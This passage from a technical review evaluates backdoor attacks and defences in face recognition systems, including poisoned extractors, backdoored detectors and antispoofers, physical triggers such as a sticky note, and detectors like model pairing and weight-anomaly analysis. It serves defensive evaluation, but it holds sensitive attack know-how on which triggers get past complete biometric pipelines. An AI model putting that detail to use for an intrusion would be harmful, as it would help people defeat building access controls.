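The simplest missing test is to repeat the correction with wrong labels. Researchers could take the poisoned photographs of Craig and set the program to make the classifier output Lucy Liu, Hugh Grant or a person picked at random. If this succeeds about as often as correction to the right name, the 100% figure does not measure whether the method recovers the identity of the person in the picture. This outcome is likely given the budgets, and the experiment would need only the existing program and images.

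A recogniser that played no part in calculating the noise would give a fairer test. Testing would start with the backdoored recogniser, to measure how ASR and recovery accuracy change between the triggered and corrected images. A separate clean recogniser could then check whether the face still looks like the right person, although it may already recognise the person before the correction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also notes that images altered to fool one model often fool others, even when the models have different designs and training data. A correct answer from the clean recogniser could therefore come from noise that works on both. Running the wrong-label images through the clean recogniser as well would show how often this happens.

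The third test concerns the use of TrueBiometric on training data. The point of cleaning the data is to train a recogniser without a backdoor, so researchers should train one and attack it. BA-BAM's evaluation did this, whatever its other weaknesses. Four recognisers would give a useful comparison:

- one trained on the poisoned data as they are, to show that the attack works;
- one trained after deleting the flagged images;
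- one trained after correcting them;
- one trained on data that were never poisoned.

For each, the paper would report clean accuracy and ASR. Deletion is the important control because it is much simpler and needs no labels or clean classifier. With only 10 to 17 poisoned images and a handful of false alarms to delete, it might barely reduce clean accuracy.

The correction could help here even if the trigger stays in the picture. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry strengthened clean-label poisoning by making the images harder to classify. TrueBiometric's noise makes them easier to classify, so a new network might be less likely to learn the trigger. But that depends on whether noise calculated for one classifier has the same effect on another during training, which only the retraining test can show.

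### The comparison with other defences

The paper ends its evaluation with a comparison in which TrueBiometric has 100% detection, 100% mitigation and a negligible loss of accuracy, while STRIP loses about 2% and RAB 6% to 16%. Wahida's team did not run the other defences on their 300 images, so these figures do not come from the same experiment. The comparison lists STRIP as specific to faces, although Gao and colleagues did not test it on faces. It also includes three entries that are not defences: the attack *MakeupAttack*, a study by Han and colleagues of how vulnerable face forgery detectors are to backdoors, and the benchmark BackdoorBench.

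The comparison also rates TrueBiometric's computational demands as low because they grow only in proportion to the number of images. That is true, but each image needs five queries to commercial models, and the paper acknowledges the resulting delays, rate limits and privacy constraints. A company that screens its employees' faces would have to send every photograph to four outside firms.

A fair comparison would test each defence on the same backdoored recogniser and triggered images, with the same limit on false alarms. STRIP and GPT-4.1 on its own could have served as baselines for detection, and Februus and the masked autoencoder as baselines for recovery accuracy. Neither of these recovery methods requires the identity of the person in the image.

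## Scoring backdoors in recognisers that compare embeddings

The closed-set ASR measures how often a recogniser classifies triggered images as the target, but a recogniser that compares embeddings has no output class for the target. The similarity threshold therefore affects whether a triggered image counts as a successful attack.

### Attack success at a fixed false match rate

Testers need to set the threshold before they measure the attack. They compare many clean photographs of different people and choose the lowest threshold τ that keeps the FMR within a limit α, such as one in 10,000. They then leave τ alone and compare photographs of people wearing the trigger with an enrolled photograph of the target. If e(x) is the embedding of image x, T(x) is the image with the trigger and g is the enrolled photograph of the target t, then

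ASR at FMR α = Pr[sim(e(T(x)), e(g)) ≥ τ | x does not show t],

where sim is the cosine similarity.

Testers have to set the threshold from clean comparisons because an operator who doesn't know about the trigger would set it that way. If they included triggered images, every successful attack would count as a false match. With false matches limited to one in 10,000, even a few of these would raise the threshold and make the backdoor look weaker than it is.

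At the same threshold, the clean FNMR replaces closed-set clean accuracy, and recovery accuracy becomes the share of triggered images that match an enrolled photograph of the person actually shown. But a face can now match two people at once. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, their similarity is 0, and an embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A threshold of 0.5 would accept it as either person. ASR and recovery accuracy can therefore total more than 100%, even when the test leaves out the target's own pictures.

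### One backdoor at two thresholds

The invented counts below describe one backdoored recogniser at two thresholds.

| Comparison | Number | Accepted at τ = 0.30 | Accepted at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, different people | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clean, same person | 2,000 | 1,990 | 1,940 |
| Person with the trigger, compared with the target | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| The same people without the trigger, compared with the target | 500 | 5 | 0 |
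| Person with the trigger, compared with their own enrolled photograph | 500 | 350 | 150 |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 lowers the false match rate (FMR) from 1% to 0.01% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 8%, but raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.5% to 3%. The same network would therefore appear to have a severe backdoor in a paper that used 0.30 and a weak one in a paper that used 0.50.

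An ASR of 8% is still serious for a system that should accept only one stranger in 10,000, because the trigger makes acceptance 800 times as likely. At the lower threshold, it makes acceptance 92 times as likely. An attacker may also get several attempts. If the attempts were independent, five at 8% each would give a 34% chance of at least one success.

*Breaking High Confidence* shows a similar dependence on the threshold for an attack that doesn't use a backdoor.

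The baseline attack in this 2026 paper presents a reconstructed face in place of the target's. It succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a strict threshold, but more often at moderate ones. Improved techniques raised the success rate at strict thresholds to up to 63.50%, and a different reconstruction network raised it above 92.80%. A low success rate at a strict threshold may therefore only mean that the attacker has not yet optimised the attack for that threshold.

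### Backdoors trained through a classifier

In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary closed-set backdoors still work when the recogniser compares embeddings. In their scenario, an attacker poisons the training data so that a person wearing the trigger can impersonate a legitimate user. They trained backdoored classifiers on 5 to 100 people, using four face recognition models, and then measured how well these networks compared faces from LFW and WebFace. The triggers included a hat, a red square, and both digital and physical sunglasses.

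The usual false non-match rate (FNMR) is reported for clean faces, along with a second FNMR for the backdoor. The backdoor FNMR is the share of triggered comparisons that fail to match the target as the attacker intended, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The table gives both rates on LFW, with digital sunglasses as the trigger and 100 people in the training data.

| Model | FMR 1 in 10,000: clean / backdoor | FMR 1 in 1,000: clean / backdoor | FMR 1 in 100: clean / backdoor | FMR 1 in 10: clean / backdoor |
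|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 77.1% / 94.4% | 57.5% / 81.1% | 32.1% / 39.9% | 12.9% / 10.6% |
| ArcFace | 77.6% / 65.9% | 59.1% / 29.5% | 33.4% / 10.1% | 10.7% / 2.5% |
| MagFace | 90.8% / 97.5% | 77.3% / 93.1% | 53.0% / 76.2% | 20.8% / 34.7% |
| QMagFace | 92.1% / 96.9% | 75.6% / 92.7% | 47.1% / 74.2% | 17.0% / 26.3% |

If both rates in a cell use the same threshold, the ASR is 100% minus the backdoor FNMR. For ArcFace, the ASR rises from 34.1% at an FMR of one in 10,000 to 97.5% at an FMR of one in ten. An FMR of one in ten is too high for any access system, because it means accepting one stranger in ten.

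A backdoor can have a near-perfect AUC and still fail often at a strict threshold. With the hat as the trigger and 25 people in the training data, ArcFace's backdoor AUC on LFW rounded to 100.0%, yet 52.6% of the triggered comparisons failed at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Some backdoors did not carry over at all. With the red square, MagFace's backdoor AUC was between 48% and 58% on both datasets, close to guessing.

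The backdoored networks also perform poorly on clean images. At an FMR of one in 10,000, every network trained with one of these four triggers rejected at least 56% of genuine pairs. The median recogniser in NIST's kiosk comparison rejects about 13% at a stricter FMR of one in 100,000. Voth and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to deploy such systems, since a buyer would notice the poor accuracy without looking for a backdoor.

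The small training set, rather than the poisoned images, may be the main cause of this damage. Training a network to distinguish only five people does little to preserve the features that distinguish everyone else. With the digital sunglasses, FaceNet's clean FNMR on LFW at a false match rate of one in 1,000 was 91.1% after training on five people and 57.5% after training on 100. Training a control network on the same people without poisoned images would show how much of the loss comes from the small training set.

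Larger training sets may allow a less damaging attack. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) report that planting a backdoor in FaceNet lowered clean accuracy only from about 86% to 84.4%. This is probably accuracy at naming known people, so the loss could be larger when the network compares the faces of unknown people.

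### What this means for existing defences

Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, argues that defences built on classifier attacks are not applicable in the real world. This is a fair criticism of methods that examine the recogniser, but not of a detector that uses only the image, such as a vision-language model, because it doesn't depend on how the recogniser works. If the backdoored models in a test are badly damaged and the clean ones are not, a detector could score well by detecting the damage, and it might then miss a backdoor in a model that works properly.

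Some defences also need outputs that an embedding recogniser lacks. STRIP calculates entropy from the probability of each name, and Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger pattern for each name. A defender could adapt Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that makes everyone match a particular enrolled face, but the target might not have enrolled yet when the defender checks the model.

To give defences a more realistic test, Voth and colleagues introduce Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, which trains the backdoor directly into the embeddings. Dane, who developed an earlier version, describes a loss with one part that preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and another that produces the malicious behaviour when it is present. Defences that succeeded against classifier backdoors need retesting on models like these, with the clean FNMR reported alongside the ASR so that readers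 can judge whether anyone would have deployed the backdoored models.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Two detection studies from Idiap come closer to how modern recognisers work. In the earlier one, *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) try to detect a backdoor from the network's weights, without any triggered images. The defender trains several networks on clean data, models how their weights normally vary, and checks whether the suspect network's weights fall within that range.

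The study trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored FaceNets on CASIA-WebFace, all starting from the same pretrained weights. Each backdoor worked for one randomly chosen source and one target. The trigger varied across eleven of the backdoored networks (an eyebrow, a flower, a white square or a checkerboard), and its position varied across the other eleven. The training task was closed-set, but the detector examined a layer near the end of the feature extractor, which an open-set system keeps when it drops the classifier.

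That layer has 512 × 1,792 weights, which the method treats as 1,792 lists of 512 numbers. It uses principal component analysis to compress each list to 76 numbers while keeping 95% of the variation. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the lists from 18 clean networks. Apart from a constant, a suspect network's score is

log P = Σⱼ log Σᵢ ωᵢ N(xⱼ | μᵢ, Cᵢ),

where xⱼ is one of its compressed lists, and ωᵢ, μᵢ and Cᵢ are the weight, centre and spread of cluster i. A low score means that the weights are unusual. The method can also read the layer the other way, as 512 lists of 1,792 numbers.

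The detector had an AUC of 1.0 with either reading, so every backdoored network scored lower than all 12 clean networks left out of the fitting. Unnervik and Marcel did not set a threshold, because they had too few networks to set aside a third group for that. A buyer with one suspect network needs a threshold, and it can't be set from the 18 networks used to fit the model, because they fit it better than new clean networks would. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had classified all 34 test networks correctly, the exact binomial intervals would allow a detection rate as low as 85% and a false alarm rate as high as 26%.

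The detector may also be responding to the extra weight that Unnervik and Marcel gave the source and target in the training loss, rather than to the backdoor, since a clean network has no such pair. They had no control set of clean networks that gave extra weight to two randomly chosen people. The networks' shared starting point probably helped the detector too. The best mixture had exactly 1,792 clusters, one for each list, which suggests that each list ended up in nearly the same place in every clean network. An honest supplier who trained from scratch, or for longer, might deliver weights that fit none of the clusters.

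The method also requires the buyer to have the clean training data and enough computing power to train perhaps 18 networks, any one of which would already be a clean recogniser. A real defender also does not know which layer contains the backdoor. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) extends the analysis to backdoors in several layers, with separate results for each layer. Checking more layers raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% false alarm rate, 20 checks would flag 18% of clean networks.

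### Comparing two recognisers on the same face

Model pairing checks each image while the recogniser is in use. Unnervik and colleagues run two recognisers on the same photograph and flag the photograph if the results disagree. If it contains a trigger that activates a backdoor in only one recogniser, that recogniser produces an embedding like the target's, while the other produces one like the source's.

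Two recognisers number and arrange their features differently, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. A single linear layer translates the embedding of one, the probe model, into the space of the other, the reference model:

e_translated = W · e_probe + c.

The program learns the matrix W and the vector c from unlabelled photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of about 70,000 faces, by maximising the cosine similarity between the translated and reference embeddings. The same similarity is the detection score, and a low value raises an alarm. The defender doesn't need the original training data or either model's weights, and doesn't need to know that either model is clean.

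The backdoored models were FaceNets with a large checkerboard or a small square as the trigger. Before the researchers selected networks for the test, the average ASR was 98.7% for the checkerboard and 39.4% for the square. They kept networks that scored at least 80% on every measure, which left 23 with the checkerboard and 6 with the square. They set each pair's threshold to flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean FFHQ photographs. The table shows the share of triggered images that the pairs missed at each setting.

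| Reference model | Probe model | Large trigger: missed at 0.1% / 1% / 5% | Small trigger: missed at 0.1% / 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 76.5% / 31.2% / 2.0% | 42.9% / 12.2% / 3.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 14.5% / 0.6% / 0.0% | 47.4% / 11.1% / 4.2% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean InsightFace | 75.6% / 36.6% / 1.9% | 80.0% / 33.2% / 4.9% |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 43.3% / 1.5% / 0.0% | 37.0% / 13.2% / 4.4% |
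| Clean InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 91.3% / 49.3% / 12.8% | 77.2% / 32.4% / 6.6% |

Averaged over the ten cases, the pairs missed 59% of triggered images at the 0.1% setting, 22% at 1% and 4% at 5%. At an entrance with 10,000 visitors a day, the 5% setting would wrongly stop 500 people daily.

The 5% setting could flag many more than 5% of genuine photographs, because the false alarm rate on FFHQ does not predict the rate on other photographs. When Unnervik and colleagues ran triggered images through pairs of clean models, this setting flagged 13% to 31% of them, although there was no backdoor to activate. The trigger may have disturbed the embeddings by covering part of the face, in which case sunglasses could do the same. Or the photographs may have differed from those in FFHQ. Testing the same photographs without the trigger would separate the two explanations. At the 1% setting,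 clean pairs flagged at most 4.2% of the triggered images, so most of the detections at that setting seem to come from the backdoor.

Pairing can work even when both models are backdoored, provided the backdoors differ. An image that activates one backdoor usually does not activate the other, so the models still disagree. If both backdoors had the same source, target and trigger, the models would agree on the wrong person. Unnervik and colleagues consider this hard for an attacker to arrange, since a company can buy its models from different suppliers. It would be much easier if both suppliers had trained on the same poisoned dataset, and unofficial copies of face datasets circulate widely. Two FaceNets, one of them clean, detected more attacks than a FaceNet paired with InsightFace, probably because two FaceNets agree more closely on clean faces. But such similar models may also be more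 likely to come from the same source.

An alarm doesn't show which of the two models is backdoored. The system can therefore stop the visitor, but it can't recover their identity without a third model or some other reason to trust one model's embedding over the other's.

Some of the misses may have been harmless. Unnervik and colleagues show a network that passed the 80% test even though its triggered images seemed to lie farther from the target than the source's clean images did. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, and Unnervik and Marcel warn that plots of this kind don't preserve distances. Still, testers should not penalise a detector for missing a triggered image that wouldn't have matched the target. In the invented example at τ = 0.50, a detector that flagged only the 40 successful attacks would have a detection rate of 8%, but no attack would get through. Testers should therefore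 also report the share of triggered images that both match the target and escape detection.

### Separating the people used for training, thresholds and testing

An extractor learns to separate the people in its training data, so it makes fewer mistakes on them than on strangers. Suppose the testers in the invented example had set the threshold using people from the training data, and only one in 10,000 of those different-person comparisons had reached 0.30. They would have reported an ASR of 92% at an FMR of 0.01%, while the system accepted one stranger in 100. New photographs of the same people would not solve this, because the extractor has already learned to tell them apart.

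The error rates should also be reported on different people from those used to set the threshold. In the example, ten of the 100,000 different-person comparisons reached 0.50. The exact 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, so the true FMR could be from 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000, even if the comparisons were independent. The threshold was chosen so that the FMR meets the limit on these comparisons, so new people are needed to test whether it still meets the limit.

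The target cannot be kept out of the training data when the attacker plants the backdoor by labelling poisoned images with the target's name, but testers can still use new photographs of the target. If the trigger is supposed to work for anyone, they can also have it worn by people who were in neither the training data nor the threshold set. In both Idiap studies, each backdoor worked for only one source, so the source was in the training data too. Researchers have to train more networks to learn about other pairs of source and target.

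Attackers can also design a trigger that makes the recogniser match its wearer with anyone enrolled, including people who enrol after the attack. Testing such a trigger requires new people as both wearers and targets.

Many face datasets contain the same celebrities, so using different datasets for training and testing does not guarantee different people. Testers have to compare the lists of names and remove anyone who appears in more than one group.

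## Testing a complete face recognition system

Most of the tests described so far gave the recogniser a prepared face image directly. At a real door, other programs process the camera picture first, and they may reject the visitor, damage the trigger or pass it on unchanged. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often a triggered face gets through the whole chain. In one of their systems, a backdoor that worked 100% of the time on the extractor alone worked 19.8% of the time through the whole chain. Another attack on a system of the same design succeeded 93.4% of the time, although the extractor contained no backdoor.

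### What each stage does to a trigger

For each face it finds, the detector outputs a box and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. If it misses the face, the attack ends at this stage. A backdoored detector can report a face where there is only a trigger, or put the landmarks in the wrong place.

Alignment is a geometric transformation, so it has no training data to poison. It rotates and scales the face until the eyes are at fixed positions, then crops the picture. This can blur a trigger or cut it off. Alignment also passes on the detector's mistakes. If the detector misplaces the landmarks, the face comes out tilted, and the later stages receive a kind of picture that was not in their training data.

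The antispoofer, which checks for printed photos and other spoofs, may also reject a real person because of something they are wearing. If the face passes, the trigger must still change the extractor's embedding enough for the matcher to accept the wrong person.

### An insider who enrols with the trigger

The previous section compared a visitor wearing the trigger with an ordinary photograph of the target. Le Roux and colleagues mainly study a different attack, in which an insider wears the trigger while enrolling. The gallery then contains an embedding of the insider's triggered face. The attack succeeds if someone else can enter as the insider because the system matches two different people who both wore the trigger. The insider's bare face may not match the enrolled one, so the insider might have to wear the trigger on every visit.

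An insider can attack a face recognition system through enrolment even if nobody has tampered with its training data or weights. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents an attack of this kind, called FIBA, and argues that attackers seldom have access to a real system's training data. The attacker calculates a pattern that makes an ordinary extractor produce similar embeddings for different people who wear it, and the insider enrols while wearing it. Inspecting the weights or the training data cannot reveal FIBA because both are clean, so testers need to look for the pattern in the enrolment photograph.

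### Twenty systems with one backdoor each

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 systems. They tested 15 attack cases, each with at most one backdoored component. Including variants such as fainter triggers, they tested more than 400 combinations of system and attack.

| Component | Training data | Performance without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
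| Detectors (MobileNetV1, ResNet50) | WIDER-Face | Average precision 97.8% and 99.0% |
| Antispoofers (AENet, MobileNetV2) | CelebA-Spoof | Equal error rate 2.8% and 4.5% |
| Extractors (GhostFaceNetV2, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50, RobFaceNet) | MS1MV2, derived from MS-Celeb-1M | FNMR 8.2% to 30.7% at an FMR of one in 10,000 |

Average precision reflects both how many faces the detector finds and how many of its boxes contain faces. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the antispoofer rejects live faces as often as it accepts spoofs. The extractor figures come from IJB-B, a harder test set than LFW.

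The backdoored extractors were usable, unlike those of Voth and colleagues. With a patch backdoor, MobileFaceNet's FNMR rose from 15.3% to 20.1%, while GhostFaceNetV2's fell from 30.7% to 26.3%. The backdoored versions had also trained for longer, so the effect of the poison cannot be separated from that of the extra training. In two other cases, the extractor failed to learn ordinary recognition properly.

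For the system tests, Le Roux and colleagues took 4,096 images of 256 people from CelebA-Spoof, half live and half spoofs. They used the spoofs to test backdoored antispoofers and the live faces for all other tests. Each half yields 2,088,960 pairs of images showing different people, all drawn from the same 256 people. CelebA-Spoof and MS1MV2 both contain celebrities, so some people may appear in both.

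The results tables list false rejection rates on clean live faces of 96.0% for AENet and 85.4% for MobileNetV2. These are probably mislabelled acceptance rates, since both networks had low error rates on their own and an intact system would otherwise reject nearly everyone. If so, a system with the MobileNetV1 detector, AENet and MobileFaceNet would admit about 92% of genuine users (99.2% × 96.0% × 96.3%).

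### From 100% to 19.8%

Le Roux and colleagues define the survival rate as the product of three rates for triggered faces:

survival rate = detector's average precision × antispoofer's acceptance rate × extractor's false match rate.

The second rate is measured only on faces that the detector has found, and the third only on pairs of faces that have passed both earlier stages, so the rates can be multiplied. The paper calls the second a false acceptance rate even for live faces, which the system should accept.

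Suppose 1,000 people wearing a small patch approach a system whose MobileFaceNet extractor contains the backdoor. The detector finds 990 of them. AENet accepts 20.5% of those, or about 203. The extractor matches 97.8% of the remaining people with the insider, so about 198 get in:

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198.

Nearly all the loss occurs at the antispoofer. If it accepted every face, the survival rate would be 96.8%. The extractor's ASR of 100% therefore shows how vulnerable the extractor is, but gives little indication of how often an attack would get through the complete system.

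The formula includes detection and antispoofing only once, for the visitor. If the system runs the same checks at enrolment, the insider must also pass them. If each had one independent attempt, the attack would succeed about 4% of the time. But the insider needs to enrol only once and may be able to retry, so 19.8% is a better estimate of the risk on each later visit.

### Which attacks got through

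The table shows results for systems with the MobileNetV1 detector, AENet and MobileFaceNet. The "stripes" trigger is a wave pattern blended over the whole face, and the "optimised pattern" is designed to excite particular neurons. The second column gives the ASR on the backdoored component alone.

| Attack | ASR alone | Face detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
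| Detector shifts landmarks, patch | 99.3% | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector shifts landmarks, stripes | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector invents a face, patch | 99.0% | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Detector invents a face, stripes | 92.8% | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Antispoofer, patch | 99.9% | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofer, glasses | 100% | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
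| Antispoofer, stripes | 100% | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofer, optimised pattern | 100% | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Extractor, patch | 100% | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor, stripes | 100% | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| FIBA, no backdoor | – | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The two extractor backdoors in the table use dirty-label poisoning. With clean-label poisoning, the patch backdoor succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on the extractor alone and survived 0.8% of the time in the complete system.

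In the landmark attack, the trigger makes the detector rotate the landmarks by 30 degrees. AENet accepted nearly all the resulting striped faces, and the extractor, which was not trained on such faces, produced similar embeddings for different people. In the other detector attack, the detector draws a box around the trigger and reports it as a face. The extractor then compares two pictures of nearly the same pattern, which would explain why they match.

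The 93.4% survival rate depends heavily on the antispoofer. With MobileNetV2 in place of AENet, the same attack survived only 0.9% of the time. No landmark attack survived more than 5.8% of the time in any of the ten systems with MobileNetV2, whereas the strong stripes survived 82% to 94% of the time in the ten with AENet. Testing only one system would have been very misleading about this attack. The patch backdoor in the extractor was much more consistent, with survival rates between 17.7% and 20.8% in all 20 systems.

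The optimised pattern worked every time on the antispoofer AENet alone but only 7.0% of the time in the complete system. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that alignment damaged the pattern. The patch did better, but its survival rate was still only 1.2%, because the extractor had no backdoor and classed the two faces as different people.

That 1.2% understates the danger. Someone who has backdoored the antispoofer can hold up a printed photo of an authorised person with the patch on it. The extractor then only has to match two pictures of the same person, as it normally does, and the attacker needs no insider. If printing and the patch did not affect matching, this attack would work about 42% of the time (99.3% × 43.3% × 96.7%).

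**Attacks without an insider.** Le Roux and colleagues also tried to build extractors that match a trigger wearer with anyone enrolled. The ASR never exceeded 15.2%, and the highest values came from extractors that had not learned ordinary recognition properly. Le Roux and colleagues report that these extractors can instead be used for the insider attack, with survival rates similar to those of extractors trained for it. With the ResNet50 extractor, the MobileNetV1 detector and AENet, this holds for the stripes, where both rates are 71.5%, but not for the patch. There, the rate is 19.7% for the extractor trained for the insider attack and 0.3% for the other, which had matched patch wearers 100% of the time when tested alone.

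A further test added a program that rejects poor-quality face images before antispoofing. The patch's survival rate in the MobileFaceNet system rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. A filter that only removes faces cannot increase the number that get through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and the increase is not evidence that quality checks help the attacker.

### How much of the match comes from the backdoor

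An intact extractor can also match two people because they wear the same conspicuous thing. The antispoofer tests provide a rough baseline, since their extractors have no backdoor. With the stripes, the intact MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of pairs and the backdoored version matched 95.3%. With the patch, they matched 2.9% and 97.8%. So the backdoor clearly explains the patch result but may have added little to the match rate with the stripes. The baseline is only rough because it used spoof images, while the other tests used live faces.

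The threshold probably also contributed. The patch and the optimised pattern had hardly any effect on intact extractors, so the rate at which these extractors matched different people should be close to the ordinary FMR. That rate was about 3% for MobileFaceNet, 0.5% for IRSE50 and 12% for RobFaceNet. An access system would normally use a stricter threshold, and the stripes might then survive much less often, particularly with an intact extractor. The unequal FMRs also make it hard to say which extractor resists the attacks best.

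### Printed triggers and a sticky note

Le Roux and colleagues added the triggers in these tests digitally, before the image reached the detector. They also tested a few physical triggers in front of a webcam. A printed pattern that makes the detector report a face where there is none had a survival rate above 95% when both the insider and the attacker used it. The landmark attack was less reliable because the landmarks flickered between the right and wrong positions, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate for it.

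The trigger for the extractor was a beige sticky note held in the hand. The researchers photographed a note 20 times, pasted the photographs onto training faces and trained a backdoored MobileFaceNet, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on digital images. They then photographed ten people nine times over two days. On pairs from the same day, the survival rate in a complete system with AENet was about 70%.

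This is much higher than the 19.8% for the digital patch. A survival rate cannot exceed any of its factors, so AENet must have accepted at least about 70% of the faces with the note. One possible reason is that a pasted square looks like image manipulation and a real note does not. Digital tests may therefore overstate how well antispoofing protects against worn triggers.

But the survival rate fell to about 20% when the two photographs came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting and other conditions. The lower figure is more relevant to most access systems, because people usually enrol well before a visit. Neither estimate is precise, because each uses little more than 50 pairs per day from ten people. The attack also failed when the hand hid two or more sides of the note, or when someone crossed out the note.

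### Removing the identities learned fastest

The paper closes with Early Identity Pruning, a defence for extractors. An extractor trained from scratch usually learns to match triggered faces sooner than ordinary ones, because a fixed patch is easier to recognise than a face. The defender therefore tracks the accuracy for each identity in the training data. After every 500 batches, the defender deletes the identity that the extractor recognises best, until ten have been deleted.

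ASR fell to zero by batch 3,000 on all five extractors, so the poisoned identity must have been among the first six deletions. The other nine or so deleted identities were not poisoned, but losing them matters little in a dataset with thousands of identities. Le Roux and colleagues report that the protected extractors recognised clean faces about as well as normally trained ones, though their plot covers only the first 8,000 batches. The published pseudocode selects the identity with the lowest accuracy, so reimplementations should follow the paper's description instead.

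This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested the protected extractors alone and did not measure survival rates in complete systems. The method also requires control over training, so it cannot help a company that buys a finished extractor. An attacker who knows about it could choose a trigger that the network learns more slowly, or poison more than ten identities. The method would not protect against a backdoored detector, a backdoored antispoofer or FIBA.

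### Limits and recommendations

Le Roux and colleagues tested simple antispoofers that only classify an image as live or spoof, because the best industrial methods and datasets are private. The use of simple antispoofers is probably the most important limitation of the results, since the antispoofer determined the outcome of many attacks. The researchers also did not try to find the best trigger for each attack, and they left out systems whose components share features or work in parallel.

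The researchers also did not test two backdoored components together. An attacker who supplied both the antispoofer and the extractor could train the antispoofer to accept the patch that activates the extractor's backdoor. In the worked example, this could raise the survival rate from 19.8% to as much as 96.8%. The researchers consider this attack harder because it requires compromising two sources, but it would be easier if a company bought both components from one supplier.

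They recommend training extractors on many identities and limiting the number of images of each. They base this on an experiment that reduced the share of poisoned images. At 0.05%, the patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet still worked at least 99.5% of the time, but at 0.01% it worked at most 4.2% of the time. Dirty-label images all carry the target's name, so a limit of 500 images per person in a dataset of five million would keep the share at or below 0.01% for one target. The safe share probably differs between systems, since the sunglasses backdoor of Chen and colleagues worked in a closed-set recogniser at about 0.01%.

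For antispoofers, they recommend existing defences for classifiers, some of which need changes first. Neural Cleanse, for example, could never flag either of an antispoofer's two classes, because with only two pattern sizes, both are equally far from the median. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2.

They also suggest that model pairing might detect the insider attack, but they did not test this. Pairing compares two extractors, so it is poorly suited to attacks in which the detector sends both the same distorted face. A buyer who inspects only the extractor could miss the attacks with the highest survival rates in these tests.

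## How the evaluations compare and how to report the three scores together

Most of the evidence on faces comes from seven evaluations. The table lists what each one tested and the control it most needed. Where a study had many images of each person or model, the "independent trials" column counts people or models rather than images, because their number limits how far a result generalises.

| Evaluation | Dataset | Object judged | Independent trials | Scores reported | Main missing control |
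|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse | YouTube Faces, PubFig, VGG-Face | Models | 4 backdoored and 3 clean models | Model verdicts, clean accuracy, ASR | Enough clean models to measure false alarms |
| Wenger and colleagues, worn triggers | Photographs of 10 volunteers | Models, training images, test images | 10 people; 60 models for Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy, ASR, detection rates | Digital triggers on the same people |
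| Doan and colleagues, Februus | VGGFace2, 170 people | Test images | 169 people, one kind of network | Clean accuracy, ASR, recovery accuracy | A second kind of network |
| Sun and colleagues, masked autoencoder | VGGFace2, 170 people | Test images | At most 170 people, two kinds of network | Clean accuracy, ASR, recovery accuracy | Larger triggers over facial features |
| Zelenkova and colleagues, BA-BAM | LFW, 12 people | Training images | One source and one target, about 47 test photographs | Detector accuracy, clean accuracy, ASR | A recogniser trained without the flagged images |
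| Wahida and colleagues, TrueBiometric | PubFig, LFW, CIFAR-10 | Training and test images | 37 poisoned and 263 clean images | Detection and false alarm rates, correction success | Correction towards a wrong name |
| Le Roux and colleagues, complete systems | CelebA-Spoof, 256 people | Whole systems | 256 people; 20 systems built from 9 components | Error rates of each stage, survival rate | An intact extractor on the same triggered live faces |

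The researchers knew the trigger in all these tests, and in most, software had added it to the picture. Only Le Roux and colleagues tested recognisers that compare embeddings. None of the seven gives a detection rate, an ASR and a recovery accuracy for the same triggered images, so none shows directly what would happen if someone wearing the trigger came to a door that used both a detector and a repair program.

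The evaluations' headline percentages cannot be ranked because they measure different things. The 100% for TrueBiometric is a share of 37 images. The 20% for BA-BAM is the share of one man's attacks that still succeeded. The 93.4% in the system tests is the share of attacks that got through, so a high number is bad. Results may also differ between tests that use the same metric and dataset. Februus, for example, reduced clean accuracy far more when Sun and colleagues ran a version of it on a different recogniser.

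Antispoofing tests have the same problem. ISO (2023) warns in the standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, that error rates from similar tests may not be comparable and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them.

### Combining the detector's errors with the recogniser's

Suppose a detector with detection rate d and false alarm rate f checks every face before the recogniser names it. The recogniser names the target for a share A_miss of the triggered images that the detector misses, and accepts a share C_pass of the genuine visitors that the detector does not flag.

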